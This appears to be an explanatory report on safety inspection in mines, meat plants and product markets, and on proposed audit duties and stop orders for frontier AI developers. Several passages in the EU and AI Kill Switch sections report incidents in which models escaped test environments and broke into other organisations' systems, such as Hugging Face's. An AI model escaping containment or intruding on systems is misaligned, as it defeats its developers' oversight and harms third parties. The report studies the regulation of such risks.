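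The authorities can enter business premises unannounced, buy products under a false identity and take them apart. Anonymous buying solves much of the problem Makofske found in Las Vegas, because a manufacturer cannot prepare a toaster for inspection once it is in a shop. It also works for goods made in foreign factories that European inspectors have no power to enter. But testing a few toasters can miss an occasional fault, and the authority learns little from it about how the factory controls quality.

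If a product is dangerous, the authority can ban its sale, order its withdrawal from shops, order a recall from customers or have online listings removed. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but the authority can skip this step when the danger is urgent. For serious risks, the authority alerts the other member states through a shared system, so that a product banned in one country does not stay on sale in another.

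Getting products back from customers is harder, because they may not hear about a recall or may ignore it. Since December 2024, EU law has generally required companies to offer customers a choice of at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. The European Commission's 2026 work programme included a European Product Act, intended to update the common rules for products and strengthen their enforcement.

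## What inquiries into disasters at inspected sites found

In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Another killed 29 men at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine that November. In 2024, liverwurst from a Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused a fatal outbreak of listeria. All three sites were subject to government inspection. Investigators could use inspectors' notes, company records and witnesses' testimony, so their reports explain why inspection sometimes fails much better than injury statistics do.

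### Upper Big Branch: more than one stoppage order a week

MSHA (2012) reviewed its own conduct at Upper Big Branch over the 18 months before the explosion. Inspectors completed the six regular inspections the law required, plus 46 spot inspections, and spent 2,682 hours at the mine. In the last 12 of those months, they issued 532 citations and orders for violations. Of these, 54 were stoppage orders for worse than ordinary carelessness, and five were for violations the company had not corrected in time. Inspectors issued only one order for imminent danger in 2009.

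Despite these orders, the mine's coal output more than tripled from 2008 to 2009, partly because it restarted its longwall, a machine that shears coal from a long face. Inspectors also sometimes closed too small an area. In one case, the company had failed to check the air at two points in the mine. The inspector noted that methane could build up and ignite, but closed only those two points. Under MSHA's policy, the order should have covered everywhere an explosion could have reached.

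On 9 March 2010, inspectors and ventilation specialists entered all three working sections in the north of the mine at the same time. They found that a wall was keeping fresh air from one end of the longwall, and a specialist ordered mining to stop. Two days later the company proposed a change to its ventilation plan, MSHA approved it the same day, and mining resumed. On 5 April methane ignited at that end of the longwall. The explosion set off coal dust, which spread the blast through the northern part of the mine. An inspector had been underground about four miles away earlier that day but had left before the explosion.

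### Warnings passed underground

The company routinely warned miners when inspectors arrived. Guards announced visitors by phone or radio, which gave foremen time to fix hazards, spread crushed limestone over coal dust to make it less explosive, or redirect air to the section the inspector was about to visit. If they could not fix a problem in time, they sometimes shut the section down, so the inspector never saw it operating normally. Two inspectors told the review team that they had heard such announcements. One of them, with a colleague, told a guard to stop, but nobody issued a citation. MSHA had given its inspectors no guidance on what counted as breaking the rule against advance notice.

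The company also hid injuries. MSHA audited its records after the explosion and found that the mine's rate of injuries causing lost or restricted workdays was 89% higher than reported for 2008 and 76% higher for 2009. MSHA fined the company $10.8 million and named its corporate culture as the root cause of the disaster.

But concealment explains only part of what inspectors missed. *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) pointed out that nobody could hide missing roof supports or coal dust throughout a mine. Inspectors had visited the tunnel at the end of the longwall four times since December 2009 without citing the company for leaving out extra supports. The roof later fell there, restricting airflow and letting methane build up. The company's inspection books also listed hundreds of uncorrected hazards. Its examiners had reported for 11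 shifts in a row that one conveyor belt needed cleaning, yet an inspector who had looked at the books estimated that the problem was three shifts old.

MSHA's review team found no evidence that the agency's staff had caused the explosion. The panel accepted this, but concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. Whether enforcement could have prevented the explosion is the more useful question for judging inspection, because a regulator can fail to prevent a disaster that somebody else caused.

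### The screening error

MSHA had a sanction for mines like this one, called a pattern of violations, under which inspectors stop work for every further serious violation. MSHA warned Upper Big Branch in December 2007, when inspectors were finding 11.6 serious violations per 100 inspection hours, nearly twice the average for underground coal mines. To avoid the sanction, the mine had to cut this rate by 30% in the first quarter of 2008. It cut the rate by 51%, to 5.7, and MSHA took no further action. In 2009, inspectors issued more citations and orders at the mine than in any of the previous nine years.

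When MSHA screened all mines again in 2009, its computer program left out eight citations at Upper Big Branch, so the mine did not appear on the list. The Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010) explained that the program had omitted violations for which the company had neither paid nor contested the fine. Without the error, MSHA could have sent a second warning in October 2009.

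The department argued that the error did not affect the disaster. A warned mine had 90 days to improve, and Upper Big Branch cut its serious violations by nearly 65% between October and December 2009 anyway, so it would have escaped the sanction again. This is probably right, but from October 2009 to March 2010 the mine still had more than nine times as many violations involving worse than ordinary carelessness, per hour of inspection, as other longwall mines. The test for improvement counted only serious violations over a short period, so a mine could pass it while its managers remained unusually careless.

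### Why MSHA's inspectors missed so much

The review team blamed much of the poor enforcement on inexperience. Budget cuts before 2006 had driven out experienced inspectors, and those who led the regular inspections at Upper Big Branch had been with MSHA for only 13 to 52 months. They were supposed to follow more than 4,500 pages of instructions. The panel doubted that more training could solve the problem, because an inspector may have to check several hundred items in one inspection. Reviews of five earlier mine disasters had found many of the same failings and recommended similar remedies.

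The team also blamed the legal requirement to inspect every underground mine four times a year. The team found six cases in which MSHA should have investigated whether managers at Upper Big Branch had knowingly broken the law. The local office looked briefly into one but dropped all six, partly because it was using its special investigators for regular inspections. The panel suggested reconsidering the quarterly requirement so that inspectors could concentrate on the worst mines.

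Judging by the team's own figures, the quarterly inspection duty seems to have been a minor cause. The office's three special investigators spent only about 8% of their available time on regular inspections, and more time on miners' complaints about retaliation. The requirement may have done more harm by taking up the time of ventilation and roof specialists. But Upper Big Branch was one of the worst mines, and inspectors were already there often, so extra visits of the same kind might not have helped much.

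Slow laboratory work was another weakness, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). An inspector collected 14 dust samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March, and the laboratory finished testing two days after the explosion. However, only one of the eight samples dry enough to test showed a violation, so a faster result might not have led MSHA to close much of the mine.

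### Pike River: an inspectorate that relied on the company

The Pike River mine exploded on 19 November 2010 when a large volume of methane ignited. Three more explosions followed over the next nine days, before crews sealed the mine. Kevin Poynter, its inspector from 2008, had more than 30 years' experience in coal mining. He testified that nobody had told him about serious violations at the mine. Barrett's *Inspectors not told of methane spikes, ignition items* reports this testimony and describes New Zealand's mines inspectors as severely under-resourced.

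According to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, the government's main inquiry, New Zealand's Department of Labour had 145 general inspectors in 2009–10, or 0.8 per 10,000 employees. That is not far below the ILO's old benchmark for rich countries, but the figure excludes mines inspectors, a separate and very small group. A country can therefore have a respectable overall ratio of inspectors to employees and still have too few inspectors who understand its most dangerous industry.

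New Zealand inspectors could issue prohibition notices, but the department let Pike River keep operating. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the commission's conclusion that "mining should have stopped until the risks could be properly managed". The commission blamed the company for pushing to produce coal before the mine was ready, and the department for lacking the focus, capacity and strategies to oversee the company. The commission knew about dangers that the company had not reported to the inspector, Poynter, so he may not have had an obvious case for closure. Its conclusion is a stronger criticism of the department, which relied heavily on what the company chose to report.

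The commission made 16 recommendations. RNZ (2012) reported that they included a separate safety agency, tougher rules for underground mines, and union-appointed check inspectors who could close an unsafe mine. Check inspectors could reduce the problem of hidden evidence, because miners see conditions that a visiting official does not. The labour minister resigned, and the government promised to act on nearly all the recommendations. It set up the new agency, WorkSafe New Zealand, in 2013.

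New Zealand had once supervised mines more closely: inspectors had to approve certain plans before work could start, and all but the smallest mines had to submit updated plans every six months. Restoring such checks would not guarantee safety. MSHA approved the roof plan at Upper Big Branch without obtaining the calculations that should have shown whether the pillars were strong enough. The panel warned that official approval can make a company less careful about finding the flaws in its own plan.

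### Boar's Head: violations recorded under daily inspection

Virginia state officials inspected the Jarratt plant under an agreement with the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat. Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak* reported that inspectors had filed 69 reports of violations at the plant before its products were recalled. They found live and dead insects, mildew, and black and green mould. Some reports from about two years earlier suggested an "imminent" threat to food safety, according to NTD's *USDA Reveals Likely Causes Behind Deadly Boar’s Head Listeria Outbreak*.

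FSIS could have stopped sales by suspending inspection, but did so only after the agency and public health officials had traced the outbreak to the plant in July 2024. By the final count, the outbreak sickened 61 people in 19 states, ten of whom died, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with 'inadequate sanitation practices'* (2025). The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and permanently stopped making liverwurst.

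FSIS's initial findings, *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), examined inspection records and the plant's own test results from January 2022 onwards. Beach (2025), in *Food Safety and Inspection Service reports on Boar's Head investigation*, quoted the review's conclusion that these indicated "a pattern of conditions that presented an elevated risk" of listeria. So the government had most of the evidence before anyone fell ill, but nobody had put it together in time.

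A simple calculation shows why it matters whether anyone adds up the findings. Suppose that each of the 69 violations had a 1% chance of contaminating food that the plant then sold. An inspector who considered each one separately would see a small risk and might reasonably ask for a clean-up. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one violation led to contamination would be

1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 50%

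The true figure could be much lower, because several reports may describe the same problem. It could also be higher, because repeated violations suggest the plant's cleaning system has failed in places inspectors have not checked.

### Four different failures

The inquiries found four kinds of failure, which did not all occur at every site.

| | Upper Big Branch | Pike River | Boar's Head |
|---|---|---|---|
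| Too few inspectors | Partly: frequent visits, but inexperienced staff and too few specialists | Yes | No clear sign |
| Hidden evidence | Yes, though some serious hazards were visible | Yes, according to the inspector | No clear sign |
| Findings never added up | Yes: a faulty screening program and a weak test for improvement | Unclear | Yes |
| Stop power not used | Inspectors used it often, but on small areas and for short periods | Yes | Yes, until the outbreak |

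More inspectors would probably have helped most at Pike River and least at Boar's Head, where officials already visited every day. When evidence is being hidden, inspectors need to arrive without warning and get information from sources other than managers. After Upper Big Branch, MSHA's inspectors began arriving in the evening in unmarked vehicles and seizing mine phones so that nobody could warn the miners underground, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*.

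Neither remedy helps if an agency does not act on what it already knows. A rule could require a senior official to review a site after a set number of serious findings and to record why work may continue. The official would need to consider the site's record over several years, because a mine can improve for one quarter and then relapse, as Upper Big Branch did. Such a rule might also make inspectors less afraid of being blamed for stoppages that seem unnecessary.

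### A near miss in Ohio

On 8 March 2011 an OSHA inspector, Rick Burns, found a man working in an unsupported trench more than ten feet deep in Mercerville, Ohio. Burns told him to get out. The trench collapsed within five minutes and could have buried him under six or seven feet of soil, according to OSHA. The agency later proposed $63,360 in penalties against the man's employer.

Burns could not order a stoppage, because OSHA has to ask a court for one, but the worker did as he was told. ISHN's *OSHA inspector's quick action helps avert employee injury* (2008) describes a similar case in Illinois, where the employer agreed to take a worker out of a trench with cracked walls. About five minutes later, a wall caved in where he had been working. These cases are unusually good evidence that stopping work can save lives, because each collapse came so soon that there is little doubt what would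 have happened otherwise.

Most stoppages that prevent an accident leave no such proof. The order at Upper Big Branch on 9 March 2010, for example, may have prevented an explosion the next day, but there is no way to confirm this.

### What disasters cannot reveal about success

Evidence from disasters has a strong selection bias. Suppose that inspectors find 1,000 deadly hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if work continues. They stop work in 900 cases and let it continue in 100. On average, there will be five disasters, and all five inquiries will find that inspectors failed to stop work. Yet the inspectors will have prevented 45 of the 50 disasters that would otherwise have happened.

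Inquiries can also make the warning signs look clearer than they were. MSHA's screening in 2010 would have flagged 91 mines instead of 16 if it had counted violations that companies were still contesting, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. Most mines with such records never have a major explosion. Investigators traced the 2024 Boar's Head outbreak to the plant in Jarratt, Virginia, but inspectors had documented unsanitary conditions at the company's plants in Indiana, Arkansas and elsewhere in Virginia (Aleccia, 2025, *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and 'general filth' at Boar's Head plants*). A regulator that closed every site with a similar record would close many that would never have had a disaster.

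The inspector general's audit includes a small test of whether the threat of a stoppage works, comparing mines with similar records that MSHA treated differently. MSHA had limited how many mines each local office could warn about a pattern of violations, because it lacked the staff to monitor them all, so ten coal mines that met the criteria received no warning. Of the eight that the auditors could follow, three had reduced their rate of serious violations by 30% or to the national average by the end of the next inspection, compared with 61 of the 65 mines that MSHA did warn.

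Both groups started with bad records, so regression to the mean should have improved both. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the threat effect than MSHA's published before-and-after figures. But eight mines is a very small sample, and local managers chose which ones to leave out. If they warned the mines with the worst recent records, those records would have tended to improve more by chance. The auditors also counted violations, not injuries, and Upper Big Branch had met the same target two years before it exploded.

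## Audit duties and stop powers over AI developers so far

Lawmakers have begun to write audit duties and stop powers for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, inside a program until the program can write, code or carry out long tasks by itself. American laws identify the most capable models by the amount of computing used to train them, and the usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations.

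By early December 2026, three American states and the European Union had enacted laws aimed at AI developers. Only Illinois's law requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, and only the EU's clearly lets a regulator take a model off the market. In Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce both audits and stop orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act only stop orders. Neither bill has become law.

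| | Status | Who audits, and how often | Who can order a stop | Test for a stop | Duration and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Enacted | No audit duty | Not among the main provisions | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Not among the main provisions | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Enacted, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission or its experts, at no fixed interval | European Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit; EU courts can review |
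| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Third party, yearly; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier at least every six months | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90; a hearing, then a court, with no automatic suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Not among the main provisions | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system can cause catastrophic harm | Order stays in force during an appeal |

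### Three state laws

California's SB 53 applies to models above the 10^26 threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), an article in the American trade publication Broadband Breakfast. The law also requires companies to report safety incidents and protects employees who disclose safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

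Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the law. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, used the term "reverse federalism" for a strategy in which matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress has been less willing to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override all three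 state laws on the subjects it covers, so Illinois might never carry out its first audit.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on the providers of the riskiest ones. According to KultureGeek's French news report *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, these providers must assess and reduce the risks from developing their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The Commission, the EU's executive, gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026.

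Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to fix a problem. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, much as national authorities can with dangerous products. The Act sets no inspection interval, so the Commission decides which models to examine and when. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

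The first test of these powers concerns incidents during safety testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, or reached the internet from them, and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said officials were still assessing the replies.

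The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply because it exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on sale. A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, a company could run a dangerous test without breaking the Act as long as nothing escaped, and the regulator could act only after containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would mean the duty to assess risks begins before any escape.

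### Who would face a federal audit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

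A company has to pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would be in the lowest tier and would not have to be audited. It could still be subject to the emergency orders described below, because they apply to every frontier developer.

In the upper two tiers, a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed that framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model scores above 20%. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and delayed the release when it had to. The auditor would not assess whether 20% is a sensible limit, though the Commerce Department would set minimum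 requirements for frameworks.

Under the bill, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the company could still choose a more lenient auditor the next year, the same weakness as in Gujarat's pollution audits. The auditor must have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would owe up to $1 million for each violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, so one missed audit could cost up to $30 million after 30 days.

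### Ongoing assessment of the largest developers

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, so it would have to consider whether the 20% limit makes sense. Its work would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

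The bill lets the verifier decide how often to report but requires at least one report every six months. This combines risk-based timing with a minimum, much as the FDA's policy does for drug factories. The verifier sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate changes to the findings first. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do in response, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government the verifier's main findings and its opinion of the company's response.

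The verifier must also tell the government within seven days if new information leads it to conclude that a safeguard it approved no longer works, perhaps because a model has unexpectedly learned to get round it. The department can demand an extra assessment at any time. The verifier also has continuing access to records, staff and systems, so the arrangement comes close to continuous supervision, although the supervisors would be private contractors.

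Verifiers accept a model's safeguards if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and would bring benefits worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 6%, the expected damage would be $60 billion and it would fail. The bill doesn't specify how a verifier should estimate such a percentage, but applicants for a licence have to submit their methods for approval.

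The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses. But people harmed in a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

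The yearly compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. Once it issued the first suitable licence, very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, whose first report could come up to six months later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the department issued that licence in December, the government might not receive a verifier's report until the middle of 2029.

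The bill requires developers to report some information faster. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

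### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of the model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

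In US mine law, a danger is "imminent" only if the harm itself is close. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the harm can be further off as long as the risk is close. A model that could help somebody build a weapon over the next two years might qualify today, though a court could read the definition more narrowly. But the bill's threshold is 50 casualties, whereas in a mine danger to a single worker is enough.

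Orders come in two stages, provisional and final. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but must normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the company receives it. If the company receives it on 1 March, it has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the company asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless a final order has replaced it.

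A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. A mine closure, by contrast, continues until an inspector finds the danger gone. Automatic expiry requires the government to keep justifying its order, but it could also end a restriction because officials missed a deadline.

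A company can shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing quickly. If it asks on 1 March, the Secretary must decide by 31 March, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision.

Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without replacing it, the company may lose 45 days of sales and never get a court ruling on whether the order was justified. The Secretary cannot issue the same provisional order again unless the facts are materially different. The company can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which generally leaves technical judgements to the Secretary.

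An order can be narrow. It might let a company keep selling a chatbot but stop the model from running programs on the internet, or bar one group of customers, or allow use only with certain safeguards. Such an order is closer to the FAA's cap on Boeing's production than to the closure of a factory. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, any later model trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by making a close copy under another name.

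The fine for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. For a model that earns $40 million a day, the maximum daily fine for one violation would be only a quarter of revenue. But wilful violators also risk up to ten years in prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the order.

The power to order a stop belongs to the Secretary, a cabinet member, whereas an ordinary mine inspector can close part of a mine. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk from a model's inadequate safeguards must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. It cannot order a stop itself, which puts it in roughly the same position as an OSHA inspector who finds an unsafe trench.

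The bill would also make an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies can supply to foreigners, to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the bill, officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a rival country. Future disputes might therefore be more about why the government imposed a restriction than about what it restricted.

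### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

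The FRONTIER Act contains no comparable duty to build a working off switch. A mine operator can clear a tunnel without special preparation, but an AI company may be unable to carry out a stoppage order if, for example, copies of its model are running in many places and nobody has a way to halt them together.

The bill applies to a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Depending on how officials define a system, a new model could be exempt for its first year on sale, when people know least about its dangers. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. Penalties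 would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act would fit that case better, because its orders can cover internal use and its reporting duty includes loss of control, with no exception for tests. Most of the Act's main ideas predate the breach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 draft by the Act's two sponsors that already included incident reporting and independent verification.

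### Where the bills stand

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its drafters split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

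Trahan has since proposed major changes to the FRONTIER Act. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, third-party audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that version. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Illinois could then probably keep its audits wherever they went further than the federal ones. Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by 29 November.

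The outline would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The current bill gives them few options between a fine and an emergency order. If a verifier reported a serious weakness that did not yet threaten an imminent catastrophe, the department could demand another assessment or seek a fine for a missed duty, but it would have no clear power to order a repair. The new power would work much like a British improvement notice and add one of the middle steps that Ayres and Braithwaite considered essential.

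Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They may prefer writing stronger rules to accepting a compromise made under the old majority. However, a Republican president can veto their bills, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any new law as uncertain.

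The most demanding proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat. Her framework for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need congressional approval. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, much as new drugs need approval before sale. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown themselves, as mine inspectors can.

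## Whether the inspection evidence transfers to AI developers

Nobody has yet measured whether inspecting an AI developer makes its models safer. Findings from factories, mines and restaurants apply only where AI developers resemble those workplaces in the ways that affected the results. Some claims about AI oversight are supported by studies that measured the effect of a similar practice elsewhere. Others rest on analogy with an industry such as banking or aviation, and some have neither kind of support.

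### Five companies instead of 7 million worksites

OSHA can visit only about 1% of the worksites it regulates in a year, so much of the research is about which ones to choose. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier AI developers. A regulator could watch all of them, so the evidence on targeting and minimum inspection rates is mostly irrelevant. The regulator would still have to decide how many people to assign to each company.

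The ILO's old benchmark of one inspector per 10,000 workers would give Anthropic about half an inspector and OpenAI less than one, even if OpenAI grew to 8,000 employees as planned. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

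Regulators of banks and nuclear plants use far more people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 dedicated staff to each of the eight most important American banks it supervises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily adopted a similar arrangement, giving desks and nearly the same access as employees to six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

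| Staffing rule | Inspectors at Anthropic | Inspectors per 10,000 employees | Inspectors for five companies of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO benchmark for rich countries | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Two residents, as at a nuclear plant | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| METR's team | 6 | 11 | 30 |
| Federal Reserve team, 2014 | 15–20 | 28–38 | 75–100 |

No inspection evidence supports any of these numbers. The ILO never published a calculation for its benchmark, and the size of a bank team reflects what one regulator thought it needed, not how many bank failures the team prevented. A ratio of inspectors to employees also misses much of the work at an AI company. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At that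 rate, an inspector covering 100 engineers would have as much code to review as 4,500 engineers wrote in 2024.

METR's team of six evaluators may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. However, if each evaluator works 1,500 hours a year, the team has about 9,000 hours, five times the yearly rate at which MSHA inspected the Upper Big Branch mine before it exploded. The explosion also shows that inspectors can spend many hours on site and still fail to recognise the worst hazard.

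Cost is not much of an obstacle. If 100 supervisors each cost $500,000 a year, including pay, equipment and support, the annual total would be $50 million. Khan estimates that the June draft of the House bill implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

### The case for a standing team

Peter Wills argued for continuous supervision of AI developers in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Supervisors of this kind can demand almost any document, attend meetings and question staff whenever they choose. Wills would also let them delay a model's release, require changes to it or reverse the release. They would start by checking how the company manages risk, and look closely at particular tests when something seemed wrong. A bank supervisor may ask an executive how they became comfortable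 with a decision, a question that is hard to prepare for with a standard report.

Supporters of continuous supervision argue that companies learn to satisfy any fixed list of requirements, that a complicated company takes years to understand, and that trouble can develop between scheduled examinations. Inspection evidence supports the first argument. Nursing homes put in less effort when an inspection was unlikely, and Las Vegas kitchens had fewer violations when staff could see an inspector coming. The other two arguments are plausible but rest on analogy with banks and nuclear plants. Full continuous supervision is expensive, so regulators mostly keep it for industries that have few companies and where accidents can do great harm. Frontier AI has few companies, and its accidents could do great harm if the warnings about catastrophic risk are right.

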